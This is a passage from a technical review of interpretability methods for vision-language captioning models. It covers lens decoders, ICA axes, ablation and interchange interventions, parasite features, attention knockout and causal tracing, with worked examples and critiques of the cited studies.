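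The decoders disagree partly because they test different things. The logit lens tests whether a state already points towards a word's output vector, LatentLens tests whether it resembles the model's state for a word in a sentence, and iLens tests whether the later layers can produce the word from the state. The same state can fail the first test and pass the other two.

### Words that do not describe the patch

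Some decoded words are the language model's predictions of what comes next in the text. For the printed word "couch", the logit lens gave "potato" and the plural ending "es", whereas LatentLens, which has no tendency to continue the text, gave "couch". When a lens decodes late layers, a word that fits the picture may therefore still be such a prediction. For example, a patch over a table could decode to "cloth" as a continuation of "table", even if the picture shows no tablecloth.

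In other cases grammatical words crowd out the objects. Saini, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Language Overwrites Vision*, applied the logit lens to layers 26–28 of a vision-language model, and patches of ordinary scenes decoded to "a", "in", "by", "and" or a punctuation mark. To find out what lay underneath, they took the vectors of words in captions and computed their top principal components, the directions along which these vectors vary most. They then removed these directions from each visual token $v$:

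$$v' = v - \sum_{i=1}^{k}\bigl((v - m)\cdot k_i\bigr)\,k_i$$

where $m$ is the average caption vector and $k_1, \dots, k_k$ are the removed directions, each of length 1. Afterwards the same patches decoded to words such as "bench", "doorway" and "refrigerator". These are 11 selected patches from four images, and one of them still decoded to a stray symbol. But linear probes for the 80 MSCOCO categories also became more accurate at every layer. Since removing directions cannot add information, the objects must have been there already, and the removal only made them easier to read. A reader who saw "by" over a refrigerator and concluded that the model had missed the refrigerator would have been wrong.

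The number words that Neo and colleagues found over the background in a photograph of apples are harder to explain. They remained after the visual tokens there were replaced, so they cannot have come from those tokens. The replacement also left the model's description of the image unchanged. Attention may have carried a real count from the apples to the background, or the language model may have produced number words without counting anything, which is what Neo and colleagues suspect. In either case, the number words do not describe the background patches where they appear.

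### Axes without words

Every method so far can return only words, yet there is no obvious word for "three patches from the left edge". Kitano, Nishida and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Vocabulary*, looked for structure in visual tokens without decoding them. They used independent component analysis (ICA), which gives each state $h$ a new set of scores

$$s = W(h - \bar{h})$$

where $\bar{h}$ is the average state. ICA chooses $W$ so that the scores are as statistically independent as possible, meaning that a token's score on one axis tells us little about its scores on the others. It uses no labels. The researchers ran it separately on each layer of Qwen3-VL-8B, LLaVA 1.5 and Gemma 3, using 740 MSCOCO photographs and 740 axes. They then looked at the 100 visual tokens with the highest scores on each axis to see what the corresponding patches had in common.

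Some axes responded to broccoli or zebras, and others to the upper left or lower right of the picture, whatever was there. A few responded to colour, though Kitano and colleagues show this only through two examples, both for black. They counted an axis as an object axis if most of its top 100 tokens showed the same category, and as a position axis if those tokens varied in position by less than the size of one patch.

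Object axes were common in the early layers of all three models and became rarer towards the middle. In LLaVA and Gemma they became more common again in the deeper layers, while in Qwen they remained rare and position axes became much more common. Yet the logit lens finds almost no object names in LLaVA's early layers. Both results can be true if early states separate broccoli from zebras along directions that do not yet match the output vectors for "broccoli" and "zebra". A drop in object axes also need not mean that a layer has lost information about the objects, because that information may have spread over several axes.

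Qwen has about 265 visual tokens per photograph, so the 100 that determine an axis's label are only the top 0.05% of nearly 200,000. They don't have to come from different photographs for the axis to count as an object axis. With as many axes as photographs, an axis that merely picked out one picture full of zebra could therefore count as a zebra axis. This is less of a worry for the overall trend than for any single axis, because the pattern across Qwen's layers was similar with only 74 axes. Repeating ICA can also give different axes, and position axes may partly reflect how a model marks the order of its inputs. Still, the axes show that visual tokens contain information for which a word-based lens would have returned an irrelevant word.

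### What to ask of a decoded label

When a paper reports that a lens finds "plate" at layer 12, readers most need to know how often the lens also gives "plate" for patches that don't show one. Suppose one patch in ten shows a plate, and "plate" is among the lens's top five words for 60% of these patches. If it is also among the top five for 45% of the other patches, perhaps because the photographs all show kitchens, only 13% of the patches labelled "plate" show one. If it is among the top five for 3% of the other patches, that share rises to 69%. The studies above mostly report the equivalent of the 60% and leave out the rate for patches without the object.

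A reader also needs to know how many words the lens could return, how many of them counted, and whether the researchers chose the layer before or after seeing the results. Pass@10 at any patch of an object is a much easier test than the top word at each patch, so the same model could score 77% on the first and 24% on the second. The results also need a control, such as running the same lens on shuffled images or an untrained connector. For a decoder as powerful as iLens, researchers should also show that it fails on states that should not contain the concept.

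Individual labels deserve more caution than the percentage of tokens found interpretable. When Krojer and colleagues retrained the same connector with a different random seed, that percentage hardly changed, but on average only half of each token's five nearest words stayed the same. Most of the new words had similar meanings, so "a building of some kind" may be a safer reading than "a mansion". Agreement between two lenses supports a label only if the lenses are likely to make different mistakes. The logit lens and iLens, for instance, both end with the same output table, so they may share its biases.

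None of this would show that the model uses what the label describes. Krojer and colleagues' models with the DINOv2 encoder wrote clearly worse captions than the others (about 4.4 out of 10, against 6.8), yet their visual tokens were about as interpretable. The researchers also tested whether deleting interpretable or uninterpretable tokens affected the caption more, but left out the results because some of the language models behaved so strangely. In reply to a reviewer, they said they don't know whether the decoded words influence what a model does.

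## Does changing a representation change the caption?

Probes and lenses cannot show whether a caption depends on what they find. To test that, a researcher changes a hidden state partway through a run, lets the network finish, and compares the new caption with the usual one.

### Three ways to change a state

Ablation replaces a state with an uninformative value. Neo and colleagues did this to the visual tokens $e_i$ that enter LLaVA's language model:

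$$e_i' = \begin{cases} \bar{e} & \text{if } i \in A \\ e_i & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $A$ is the set of chosen positions and $\bar{e}$ is the average visual token over 50,000 photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled collection. If $A$ covers the plate in the sandwich photograph, LLaVA should stop mentioning a plate. (Other researchers ablate single neurons, or leave the states alone and block attention between positions, which is called attention knockout.)

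An interchange intervention copies a state from a run on one image into a run on another. For vectors $v^a$ and $v^b$ from images $a$ and $b$, *Interpreting DeepStack-Style Vision-Language Models* writes the new vector as

$$v' = v^a + k\,(v^b - v^a)$$

With $k = 0$ nothing changes, and with $k = 1$ the vector from image $b$ replaces the one from image $a$. If $b$ is a copy of the sandwich photograph with the plate recoloured blue, the caption for $a$ should mention a blue plate. This prediction is stricter than the one for ablation, because many kinds of damage could make a network drop the word "white" but few would make it write "blue".

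A directed edit needs no second image. Banayeeanzade and colleagues use the later layers that iLens runs in isolation to calculate which change in a state would make a chosen word $c$ more likely. Let $s_c(h)$ be the log-odds of that word, $g$ the gradient of $s_c$ with respect to the state $h$, and $s^*$ the log-odds they want. The edited state is

$$\tilde{h} = h + \frac{s^* - s_c(h)}{\|g\|^2 + \epsilon}\; g$$

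where $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that avoids division by zero. Suppose "blue" has a probability of about 5%, so its log-odds are −3, and the target is 99%, or log-odds of 4.6. If $g = (1, 2, 2)$, then $\|g\|^2 = 9$ and the edit adds $7.6/9 \approx 0.84$ times $g$. A state of $(2, 1, 2)$ becomes about $(2.8, 2.7, 3.7)$. The formula treats the log-odds as if they changed in a straight line, so in a real network the probability can end up well away from 99%. To replace white with blue, one first pushes "white" towards a probability of 1% and then "blue" towards 99%.

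### Adding and removing objects

In the master's thesis *Understanding what a captioning network doesn't know*, Yip (2019) studied captioners built around standard image classifiers. Earlier research had linked groups of units in such classifiers to concepts that people recognise. Yip altered the activations of units in the image encoder and looked for the effect in the captions, partly because anyone can read a caption. Yip also pasted small pictures of single concepts into photographs, and the resulting captions showed that training had created associations between words with quite different meanings.

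Such ties make any intervention harder to interpret. Suppose pasting a surfboard into a street scene made a captioner add "wave" to the caption. Altering a surfboard unit might have the same effect, and someone who saw it might wrongly conclude that the unit stood for waves. Pasting gives the network a real, if odd, image, but unlike altering a unit, it doesn't show where the network represents the object, because the change passes through every layer.

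Neo and colleagues asked which of LLaVA's input tokens contain the information about an object. It might be in the visual tokens over the object, or in register tokens, a few background tokens that have unusually long vectors and seem to hold information about the whole image. They chose MSCOCO photographs with fewer than four labelled objects, one of which covered about 2–4% of the picture and appeared only once. To exclude objects that the model could guess from the scene, they covered this object with noise and kept the photograph only if the model then failed to identify it.

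Each model described each image twice, before and after some of the visual tokens were replaced with the average token. The table shows how often an object named in the first description was missing from the second. LLaVA-Phi is related to LLaVA 1.5 but uses a different language model. The token counts are averages for LLaVA 1.5.

| Visual tokens replaced | Number | LLaVA 1.5 | LLaVA-Phi |
|---|---|---|---|
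| Over the object | 12.6 | 33% | 47% |
| Over the object and next to it | 33.4 | 72% | 83% |
| Chosen by gradient | 40 | 49% | 61% |
| Random | 40 | 2% | 9% |
| Random | 250 | 24% | 21% |
| Register tokens | 3.1 | 5% | 8% |

The gradient method estimates how much each token contributed to the answer "Yes" when the model is asked whether the object is in the image. Replacing 33 tokens at and around the object removed it from more descriptions than replacing 40 tokens chosen by the gradient method. It also removed the object from far more descriptions than replacing 250 random tokens, which make up more than two fifths of the image. Replacing the register tokens had little effect.

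The figures for LLaVA 1.5 come from very few images. Neo and colleagues describe a dataset of 4,318, but the percentages in that column are all multiples of 1/39, or of 1/41 in the random rows. So 72% is 28 of 39 descriptions, 49% is 19 of 39, and 2% is 1 of 41. The 95% interval is roughly 56–83% for the first figure and 34–64% for the second. The difference between object tokens and random tokens is far too large to be chance, but the lead over the gradient method is less certain. LLaVA-Phi's percentages fit 1,140 descriptions and show the same order with a gap of 21 points, so the finding does not depend on those 39 images.

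The gradient method was also at a disadvantage in this test because it selected tokens for a yes-or-no question rather than a description. But it did worse on the yes-or-no question too. Replacing the object's tokens and their neighbours changed 51% of LLaVA 1.5's answers from "Yes" to "No", compared with 36% for the tokens the gradient method selected and none for 40 random tokens. On questions such as "What is on the bed?", the figures were 87%, 50% and 0%, apparently out of 90 questions.

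Ablating only the tokens over the object removed it from just a third of LLaVA 1.5's descriptions, about as many as ablating 20 tokens chosen by gradient. CLIP lets patches exchange information, so neighbouring tokens probably carry some of what the model needs to recognise the object. Other neighbouring tokens may overlap the object's edges.

This is good evidence that LLaVA's descriptions depend on the tokens at an object's position, but it reveals little about what those tokens represent. Substituting the average token removes shape, colour, texture and everything else at once. The score also measures only whether the object's exact name appears, so a switch from "sofa" to "couch" would count as a loss, while damage to the rest of the description would not count. Because the noise test excluded guessable objects, the result doesn't show how often a caption would stop mentioning an object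 that the model could infer from context, such as a plate inferred from a sandwich.

### Changing one property

Swapping a colour is a more specific test than erasing a patch. In *Interpreting DeepStack-Style Vision-Language Models*, researchers took 64 photographs with two objects each, recoloured one object at a time from red to blue, and asked the models about the colours of both. These models feed image information into the language model by two routes, at its input and at several later layers. The researchers used vectors from the recoloured photograph for one route and vectors from the original for the other.

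In Qwen3-VL-8B, the swap at the input turned 81 of 124 answers about the recoloured object to "blue", but only one answer about the other object. The swap at the later layers changed none. In the original DeepStack model, the swap at the later layers changed 80 of 128 answers and the swap at the input changed only six. In each model, changing the image vectors at one of these two places changes the reported colour of one object and almost nothing about the other. This comes much closer to meeting Harding's Use criterion than erasing a whole patch does.

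The comparison with the other object is weaker than it looks because that object was already blue in 74 of the 128 cases. Even if the swap had pushed every answer towards "blue", the answers in those cases would have stayed the same. The researchers therefore also compared the probabilities of "blue" and "red", which can shift even when the answer does not change. In artificial scenes, they moved the copied vectors to the position of the other object, and this had a stronger effect on the answer about that object. A general preference for "blue" is therefore a less likely explanation.

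Banayeeanzade and colleagues tested their directed edits on 50 artificial CLEVR scenes with one object each, leaving out scenes that a model described wrongly before the edit. They asked the model for the object's colour and shape in a fixed two-word format. Editing one layer at a time, they shifted the visual tokens over and immediately next to the object towards a different, randomly chosen colour and shape. The normal model, with its attention intact, then produced the answer.

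The score is the average of how much more often the new pair of words came out on top and how much less often the old pair did, averaged again over layers. On OmniGen2, a model that both interprets and generates images, iLens scored about 50%, while the best alternative scored less than 10%. iLens also scored highest in nearly all comparisons on the other four models. But because the models had answered correctly for every scene before the edits, a method would also score 50% if it always removed the old answer and never brought the new one out on top. This seems to matter, because the separate results show that the edits suppressed the old words more consistently than they produced the new ones.

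The scoring also made it easier for the edits to succeed. The researchers put the new colour into the answer before measuring the probability of the new shape, so the model never had to write the whole answer by itself. The test used two-word answers rather than captions.

A deeper problem is that the formula selects whatever change in the state makes a word more likely. If the edit makes a model answer "blue", this shows that the visual tokens can influence the colour word, but the model may normally encode blue differently. Yetman's point about maps suggests a way to check. If an edit really gives the model the information that the plate is blue, it should also affect other uses of that information, such as the answer to "Is the plate the same colour as the sky?". Banayeeanzade and colleagues ran a similar test on language models, replacing a concept such as France with China and asking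 about the capital, the language and the continent. When they counted words among the model's top ten, the shift towards the new answers was 26 points for Qwen3.5-9B but only 3 for Gemma 3 with 12 billion parameters. We would learn more from running the same test on images than from seeing one colour word change.

### Unfamiliar states and second copies

If a changed state never occurs in normal use, the network's response to it may reveal little about how the network normally works. Neo and colleagues used the average token partly for this reason. Visual tokens are typically much longer vectors than word tokens, and they wanted the replacement to resemble the language model's usual visual input. The changed input is still somewhat unusual, because an average of vectors that point in different directions is shorter than most of them, and because few photographs contain 33 identical patches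 in a block.

The test with random tokens partly answers this objection. Putting the average token in 40 random places removed the object's name from only one description in 41, so the average token does not by itself disrupt LLaVA's descriptions. But the random places were scattered over the picture, whereas an object's tokens are next to each other, so a block of the same size elsewhere in the picture would have been a better control.

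An unfamiliar state is also not always harmful. According to Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, Grant and colleagues distinguish two cases. The unfamiliar part of a state makes no difference if it lies in directions that later layers ignore, but it can make the result misleading if it triggers computations that would not otherwise have occurred.

The choice of replacement can reverse a conclusion. *Interpreting DeepStack-Style Vision-Language Models* removed the image information at the language model's input but left it intact at the later layers. One version of the test replaced the removed information with zeros, and another replaced it with the average over 48 images. The table gives the percentage of correct answers to questions about the properties of objects in about 1,000 photographs.

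| Vectors at the input | Granite | Original DeepStack model |
|---|---|---|
| From the image | 73.3 | 79.5 |
| Zeros | 11.7 | 76.1 |
| Average | 69.8 | 29.4 |

Replacing the input vectors with zeros suggests that Granite depends on them and DeepStack hardly needs them, but replacing them with averages suggests the opposite. Neither replacement contains any information about the particular photograph, so a model that still answers well with one of them does not need that information. By this reasoning, both models can answer these questions almost as well from the later layers alone, and the large drops must come from the effect of a particular replacement on the model. A good result after ablation is therefore easier to interpret than a bad one, and a bad one is worth retesting with another value.

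But a model that can work without a state may still use it when it is available. In the same study, the researchers gave the later layers of Qwen3-VL-32B vectors from an image with differently oriented stripes. This changed 20% of the answers about the stripes when the input vectors came from a sharp image, and 81% when they came from a slightly blurred one. Without the swap, the model still answered every question about the blurred image correctly. The later vectors therefore seemed fairly unimportant when the input image was sharp, although the model could rely on them heavily. If a caption still contains "white" after an ablation, a second copy of the information may likewise be the cause.

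### Damage to neighbouring information

Replacing a whole token removes too much if the question is about colour alone. Amnesic probing, a method from research on language models, tries to remove a single property. The researcher trains a linear probe for the property, finds the direction it relies on, and removes that direction from every state. For a direction $w$ of length 1,

$$h' = h - (w \cdot h)\,w$$

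The researcher then trains a new probe on what is left and repeats the process until no linear probe does better than guessing. If the network's output gets worse, the network seems to have been using the property. Harding discusses the underlying technique, iterative null-space projection, among the interventions that approximate the test for Use.

Removing a probe's direction from a state can remove other information too. Suppose a state consists of two numbers, the first for the plate (1 for white, −1 for blue) and the second for the table (1 for light, −1 for dark). If white plates mostly stood on light tables in the probe's training photographs, training may give the probe the direction $w = (0.8, 0.6)$. For a white plate on a light table, $h = (1, 1)$ and $w \cdot h = 1.4$, so subtracting $1.4w$ leaves $(-0.12, 0.16)$. Little information remains about either the plate's colour or the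 table's brightness. If the caption then gets worse, we can't tell which loss was responsible.

A common control removes the same number of random directions. This shows how much losing any part of its states damages the network, but it would miss this mistake because random directions are unlikely to carry the brightness of the table. Harding's requirement that probes for other properties work as well after the edit as before would catch it, and so would training the probe on photographs in which the colours of plates and tables are unrelated.

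The method can also remove too little. It hides the colour from linear probes, but later layers are nonlinear and may still recover it. A caption that still includes "white" is therefore weak evidence that the network had not been using the colour information.

### Edits that work through a dormant path

When researchers copy a state from one run to another, they often copy only the part that lies along one direction, hoping to change just one property. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed that such a swap can produce the expected output for the wrong reason.

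Suppose, for example, that a state consists of two numbers. The first is 1 for a blue plate and −1 for a white one, but no later layer uses it. A positive value of the second makes the network write "blue", but in normal use this number is always 0 and the network takes its colour word from somewhere else. The state is then $(-1, 0)$ for a white plate and $(1, 0)$ for a blue one.

Copying the first number from the blue run to the white one does nothing, because nothing reads it. Copying the second does nothing either, because it is 0 in both runs. But now copy the part that lies along the diagonal $u = (1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$:

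$$h' = h^{\text{white}} + \bigl(u \cdot (h^{\text{blue}} - h^{\text{white}})\bigr)\,u = (-1, 0) + (1, 1) = (0, 1)$$

The second number is now 1, and the network writes "blue". The swap took its information from a number that the network does not use, and changed the caption through a path that had been inactive. A researcher who searched for the direction with the strongest effect would find this diagonal and might claim that it represents the colour of the plate.

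According to Sutter, Yao and colleagues, Wu and colleagues replied that using an ignored direction is not in itself a fault. A network may really store colour along a diagonal even if the next layer uses only one component of it. A correct swap would then also change an ignored component, as the misleading swap does. Makelov and colleagues do not reject such swaps either, but they ask for further evidence that the network uses the chosen direction.

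Sutter and colleagues think the problem is wider. In their examples, one direction separates the inputs and the other steers the output, and both can be active in normal use, but the network does not connect them. On Pythia-1B, a small language model, they trained a swap to make the verb plural if the subject was a woman and singular if it was a man. The swap worked, even though English has no such rule and the model doesn't follow one. They call such a false finding a parasite feature.

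Sutter and colleagues also studied two-digit addition in Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, where they looked for a plausible feature, whether there is a one to carry. A trained swap changed the tens digit as if it had switched the carried one on or off. But when they removed the two dimensions the swap used, the model still got 98.8% of sums right, compared with 99.1% before. Removing two random dimensions had about the same effect. The model evidently did not need these dimensions to add, although the researchers note that networks can sometimes make up for a missing part.

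They offer a second check, which is to see where the unedited states lie. When a direction really encoded whether the subject was singular or plural, the states for sentences with plural subjects already lay in the region where the model writes a plural verb. In the parasitic cases, the unedited states for singular and plural subjects lay together in a region where the output did not change, and only the swap moved them out of it. For a captioner, one would check whether the states for photographs of blue plates already lie on the "blue" side of the supposed colour direction.

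### Maps that fit any algorithm

Causal abstraction also uses interchange interventions, but to test a hypothesis about a whole computation. The researcher writes down a simple algorithm, such as "find the plate, look up its colour, write the colour word", and looks for the variable "colour" in the network. Since the variable may not correspond to a single number in the hidden state, a trained map $\phi$ first converts the state into new coordinates. The researcher replaces one coordinate with its value from the run on another photograph, converts the result back with $\phi^{-1}$, and lets the network continue. If the output changes as the algorithm predicts for nearly all pairs of photographs, the network counts as implementing the algorithm.

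This only works if $\phi$ is restricted. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that, under fairly weak assumptions, an unrestricted map can match any network to any algorithm. One assumption is that different inputs give different hidden states, so the map can, in effect, identify the photograph from its state and compute the colour itself. Another is that suitable hidden states can produce every output, so the inverse map can select a state that makes the network write the word the algorithm specifies. The network contributes only a distinguishable state for each photograph and some way to produce each word.

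Their experiments show that this happens in practice. The task was to work out who receives something in an unfinished sentence such as "Mary and John went to the shop, and John gave a drink to". With flexible maps, untrained language models with random weights matched the algorithm perfectly. The smallest trained models also matched it, though they could not do the task. However, the maps needed for a perfect match became simpler during training, so their complexity carries some information about the network.

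The usual remedy is to allow only linear maps. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* noted in August 2025 that nobody had found a variable in a pretrained large language model that plays a causal role and requires a non-linear map. Small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences, however, do contain non-linear representations. The lack of such findings in language models suggests that researchers miss little by using only linear maps, but they have mostly searched with linear maps and may have missed non-linear variables for that reason. The restriction also does not fully remove the problem, since parasite features appeared with linear maps too.

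The result does not affect every intervention. Neo and colleagues chose the tokens by their position in the picture, without training a map. Copying a whole visual token from one photograph to another doesn't need a map either. The risk of a misleading result grows with the amount of fitting an intervention involves, much as it does with powerful probes. An untrained network is a useful control for both.

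### What a sound captioning test would involve

To test whether a captioner uses its representation of a plate's colour, one could start with a few hundred pairs of photographs that differ only in that colour, each with a second object whose colour stays the same. If the captioner uses the representation, changing it from one colour to the other should change the plate's colour word but not the rest of the caption. The second object should seldom have the plate's new colour, so that a general push towards that colour would also change the second object's colour word and could be detected.

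The swap has to be in place before the network writes its first word. Otherwise the network could copy the old colour from text it has already written, as apparently happened in Osaka and colleagues' counting experiment. Recording both the finished captions and the probabilities of the colour words is also useful. In Qwen3-VL-8B, swaps at the later layers shifted the probabilities slightly towards "blue" but changed no answers. A researcher who checked only the captions would have missed this effect, and one who checked only the probabilities might have overestimated its importance.

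The swap needs several other runs for comparison. Copying a state back into its own run tests the software and should change nothing. Swapping in vectors from a photograph with a plate of the same colour should leave the colour word unchanged. A change of equal size in a random direction shows how easily any disturbance alters the caption, and the same swap over a neighbouring block of the table shows whether position matters. If the swap relies on a trained direction or map, it should work on photographs not used in training, and the same training should fail on a network with random weights. Removing the direction should then make the colour words less accurate, unless the network holds a second copy of the colour information.

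It would also help to ask the network other questions about the plate, and to report the number of images and separate figures for how often the old colour disappears and how often the new one replaces it.

The same set-up could also test Harding's third criterion, Misrepresentation, using photographs in which the network gets the colour of the plate wrong. Researchers use a related edit to try to delete hallucinated objects from captions.

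## By what route does image content reach the caption?

Neo and colleagues showed that LLaVA's descriptions depend on the visual tokens at an object's position. LLaVA computes each new word from the hidden state at the last position of the text, so information about the object has to reach that position through attention. It could go there directly from the visual tokens, or it could go first to the words of the prompt or to a few visual tokens that collect information about the whole image. Researchers need to know the route in order to choose which hidden states to probe and edit.

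### Why attention weights are weak evidence

Each layer has several attention heads, which work in parallel. At position $i$, a head gives every available position $j$ a weight, and the weights sum to 1. Basu, Grayson and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Information Storage and Transfer in Multi-modal Large Language Models*, write the contribution of position $j$ to position $i$ as

$$a_{ij} = \sum_{k} A_{ij}^{k}\,h_j\,W_V^{k}\,W_O^{k}$$

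Here $A_{ij}^{k}$ is the weight from head $k$, $h_j$ is the hidden state at position $j$, and the trained matrices $W_V^{k}$ and $W_O^{k}$ determine what the head copies from that state. From the weight alone, we can tell how strongly a head copies from a position, but not what it copies or whether later layers use it.

Early work on captioning transformers relied on attention weights. In *What Does a Language-And-Vision Transformer See*, Ilinykh and Dobnik (2021) studied a network that relates 36 detected objects per photograph to each other through six layers of attention. In the first layer, 50% of the links joined objects with related names, such as a cow and its tail, compared with 41% in the last layer. The deeper layers linked objects that were further apart, and more of their links matched pairs of nouns in human captions. Ilinykh and Dobnik took this as a sign that learning to write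 captions had influenced the visual part of the network. However, their matching procedure counted only links between objects from different thematic groups, which the deeper layers make more of anyway. They also changed nothing in the network, so we can't tell whether its captions depended on the links.

A position can receive a large attention weight even if it holds almost no useful content. Serra, Ortu and colleagues (*The Narrow Gate*, 2024) found an example in Chameleon-7B, a model trained from scratch to produce both text and images. In its middle and final layers, the last image token received 66–86% of the attention from text positions to the image. Yet when they compared that token's states across photographs of animals, the photographs with the most similar states almost never showed the same kind of animal.

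A more direct test is to edit the attention weights and see whether the caption changes. Rahmanzadehgervi, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *TAB*, did this with two networks that describe the difference between two images. The first network's image encoder ended in an ordinary attention layer with 12 heads. In the second, they replaced that layer with a single head and removed the skip connection, which normally adds a layer's input to its output and so lets information bypass the attention. They also added a gate that closes when the head gives the image no weight. They trained both networks to attend to the place where the images differ.

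The researchers then set all weights on the image to zero or, when the caption was wrong, moved the weights to the correct place. The table shows the percentage of correct captions for pairs of photographs that differ by one object.

| Layer | Weights | Reports a change | Names the right object |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 heads | Original | 99.97 | 89.78 |
| | Zero | 99.97 | 89.76 |
| | Corrected | 99.97 | 89.80 |
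| Single head | Original | 99.93 | 88.92 |
| | Zero | 0 | 0 |
| | Corrected | 100 | 91.49 |

Editing the 12-head layer had almost no effect. Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues suspect that information bypasses it, and the skip connection is an obvious path, since earlier layers have already compared the images. A map of that layer's attention could therefore look sensible without showing what the caption depends on. The single head controls the caption because they built the network that way, so its success doesn't make attention maps from ordinary networks more trustworthy. Even in the single-head network, correcting the attention weights fixed fewer than a quarter of the wrong object names. The network evidently sometimes fails to recognise an object even when its attention is in the right place.

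### Attention knockout

Attention knockout closes a route instead of measuring its weight. The researcher chooses which positions to cut off, which positions they may no longer draw on, and in which layers. If $s_{ij}$ is a head's score for position $j$ before it turns the scores into weights, the new weight is

$$A_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}+m_{ij}}}{\sum_{k\le i} e^{s_{ik}+m_{ik}}}$$

where $m_{ij}$ is $-\infty$ for a blocked pair and 0 for every other pair. Since $e^{-\infty}=0$, the blocked position gets no weight. The researcher applies this to every head in the chosen layers, lets the model finish and compares the result with its usual output.

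Suppose an attention head at the last position gives a weight of 0.3 to the visual tokens over a plate, 0.2 to the rest of the image and 0.5 to the text. If we block attention to the plate, the other two weights rise to about 0.29 and 0.71, because they must sum to 1. Knockout therefore also increases the remaining weights, which can itself disturb the model.

Ablating the plate's tokens would remove their information from the whole language model, whereas knockout leaves the tokens intact, so other positions can still use them. Osaka and colleagues note that, in their version, everything the model computed before the block also remains. If the caption still mentions the plate, the information may have reached the last position in an earlier layer or through another word.

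### Causal tracing

In causal tracing, the researcher damages a run and looks for states that repair it. Basu and colleagues use three runs. In the clean run, LLaVA receives a photograph of the Space Needle and the question "Which city is this building located in?", and they record its states and the probability of "Seattle". In the corrupted run, they replace "this building" with "Taj Mahal", so the question no longer requires the photograph and "Seattle" becomes unlikely. They then repeat the corrupted run, but copy in the clean output of one layer, or a few neighbouring layers, at one position. The effect of that output is

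$$P_{\text{restored}}(\text{Seattle}) - P_{\text{corrupted}}(\text{Seattle})$$

If the probability is 0.02 in the corrupted run and 0.50 after the copy, the effect is 0.48. Researchers usually corrupt text by adding random noise to a few words. Adding noise to all 576 visual tokens damaged LLaVA so badly that copying states back hardly helped, so Basu and colleagues changed the question given to the model instead.

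The largest effects were in the early layers, at the words that refer to the image. Copying one layer at a time had the clearest effect at the feed-forward steps of the first four layers. In the text-only model that LLaVA is built on, the corresponding layers were 4 to 7. Some of the early effect may come from undoing the change of words, since the early layers at "this building" also process the words themselves.

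*Towards Vision-Language Mechanistic Interpretability* (Palit, Pandey and colleagues, 2023) used causal tracing on BLIP, an earlier image-and-text model, and found that the later layers mattered. This need not contradict the result for LLaVA. Palit and colleagues added noise to the whole image and left the question unchanged. BLIP's architecture also differs, since each of its text layers can draw directly on the image encoder's output, while LLaVA receives that output only at its first layer.

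In *V-SEAM*, Wang, Hu and Jiang (2025) edit only the relevant part of the image, for instance by turning a red object green, rather than adding noise or changing the question. They then copy states from the run on the original image into the run on the edited one. In LLaVA 1.5 and InstructBLIP, information about which object was present mattered mainly around layers 5–10, and information about properties and relations around layers 9–15. They kept only questions that a model answered correctly before the edit and wrongly after it, so the results describe cases where the answer clearly depended on the image.

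### Do a few visual tokens summarise the image?

Basu and colleagues also calculated how much each visual token contributes to the words that refer to the image, and found that roughly the last 36 of LLaVA's 576 visual tokens contributed most. They suggested that these tokens might summarise the image, but left the idea to future research.

Neo and colleagues used knockout on LLaVA 1.5 to test whether the last row of visual tokens collects a summary of the image. If it does, cutting that row off from the rest of the image should make the answers worse. They asked questions such as "What is on the bed?" about 100 images and supplied the start of the answer, "It is a". The table gives the share of originally correct answers that remained correct.

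| Blocked route | Layers 1–10 | 11–20 | 15–24 | 21–31 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| From the object and adjacent tokens to the last position | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.67 |
| From all other visual tokens to the last position | 0.88 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.82 |
| From the rest of the image to the last row of visual tokens | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Blocking the route into the last row made no difference, while blocking the direct route from the object did the most damage in the middle-to-late layers. Neo and colleagues conclude that LLaVA does not rely on a summary in the last row, at least for identifying objects.

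But this test doesn't quite address what Basu and colleagues observed. They measured the largest contributions in the language model's first attention layer, when the visual tokens have not yet exchanged any information inside the language model. Any summary would have to come from CLIP, and Neo and colleagues' block comes too late to prevent that. The last row also contains only 24 tokens, so about a dozen of the suspected tokens lie outside it.

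Their earlier ablation is better evidence against a summary made by CLIP. If the last tokens already described the whole image, replacing the tokens around an object should not have removed the object from most descriptions. The last visual tokens might contribute so much simply because they are closest to the question. One could settle this by blocking the text's access to only those 36 tokens and asking both kinds of questions.

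The tasks differ in what they require of the model. Basu and colleagues asked factual questions such as "Name a movie directed by this director". LLaVA must recognise the person and then recall a fact, so it makes sense for image content to go to the words "this director" first. To say what is on the bed, LLaVA needs only the object's name, which could go straight to the last position. Even so, 67% of the answers survived when that route was blocked in every layer, which means much of the information must also travel another way.

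Image content probably passes through the words of the question on its way to the output. Zhang, Yadav and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-modal Information Flow in Multimodal Large Language Models*, extended knockout to separate the possible routes, blocking connections among the image, the question and the last position in turn. *From Senses to Decisions* (2026) reports a similar test on Qwen2.5-Omni-3B, using questions about videos. Cutting the question off from picture and sound in the middle layers greatly reduced accuracy on every task, while cutting off only the last position had almost no effect.

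### Free descriptions

A request to describe an image doesn't specify which details the model will need. Kaduri, Bagon and Dekel (2024), in *What's in the Image?*, studied this case with InternVL2-76B, the prompt "describe the image" and 80 MSCOCO photographs. A language model compared the objects in the description produced after each change with those in InternVL2's usual description. The resulting F1 score runs from 0 to 1 and falls when objects disappear or new ones appear. Even harmless changes gave only about 0.8, mostly because it is often unclear what counts as the same object.

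When the description's words were blocked from accessing the image in every layer, F1 was still 0.4. The model could learn about the photograph only through the prompt, so the hidden states at the prompt's three generic words must have contained information about the image. They seem to capture the main subject but little detail. One description still mentioned a pigeon but omitted the bagel it was standing on, and another described an officer's white cap as black.

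Blocking information flow from the image to the prompt, while leaving the direct route from image to description open, reduced F1 to zero. Kaduri and colleagues take this as proof that the prompt's states hold an essential summary of the image. But in their examples, the model's output was an apology saying that it could not describe images. The model may have needed the prompt's states only to detect that an image was present. One could test this by starting the description with "The image shows" and checking whether the model goes on to name the right objects.

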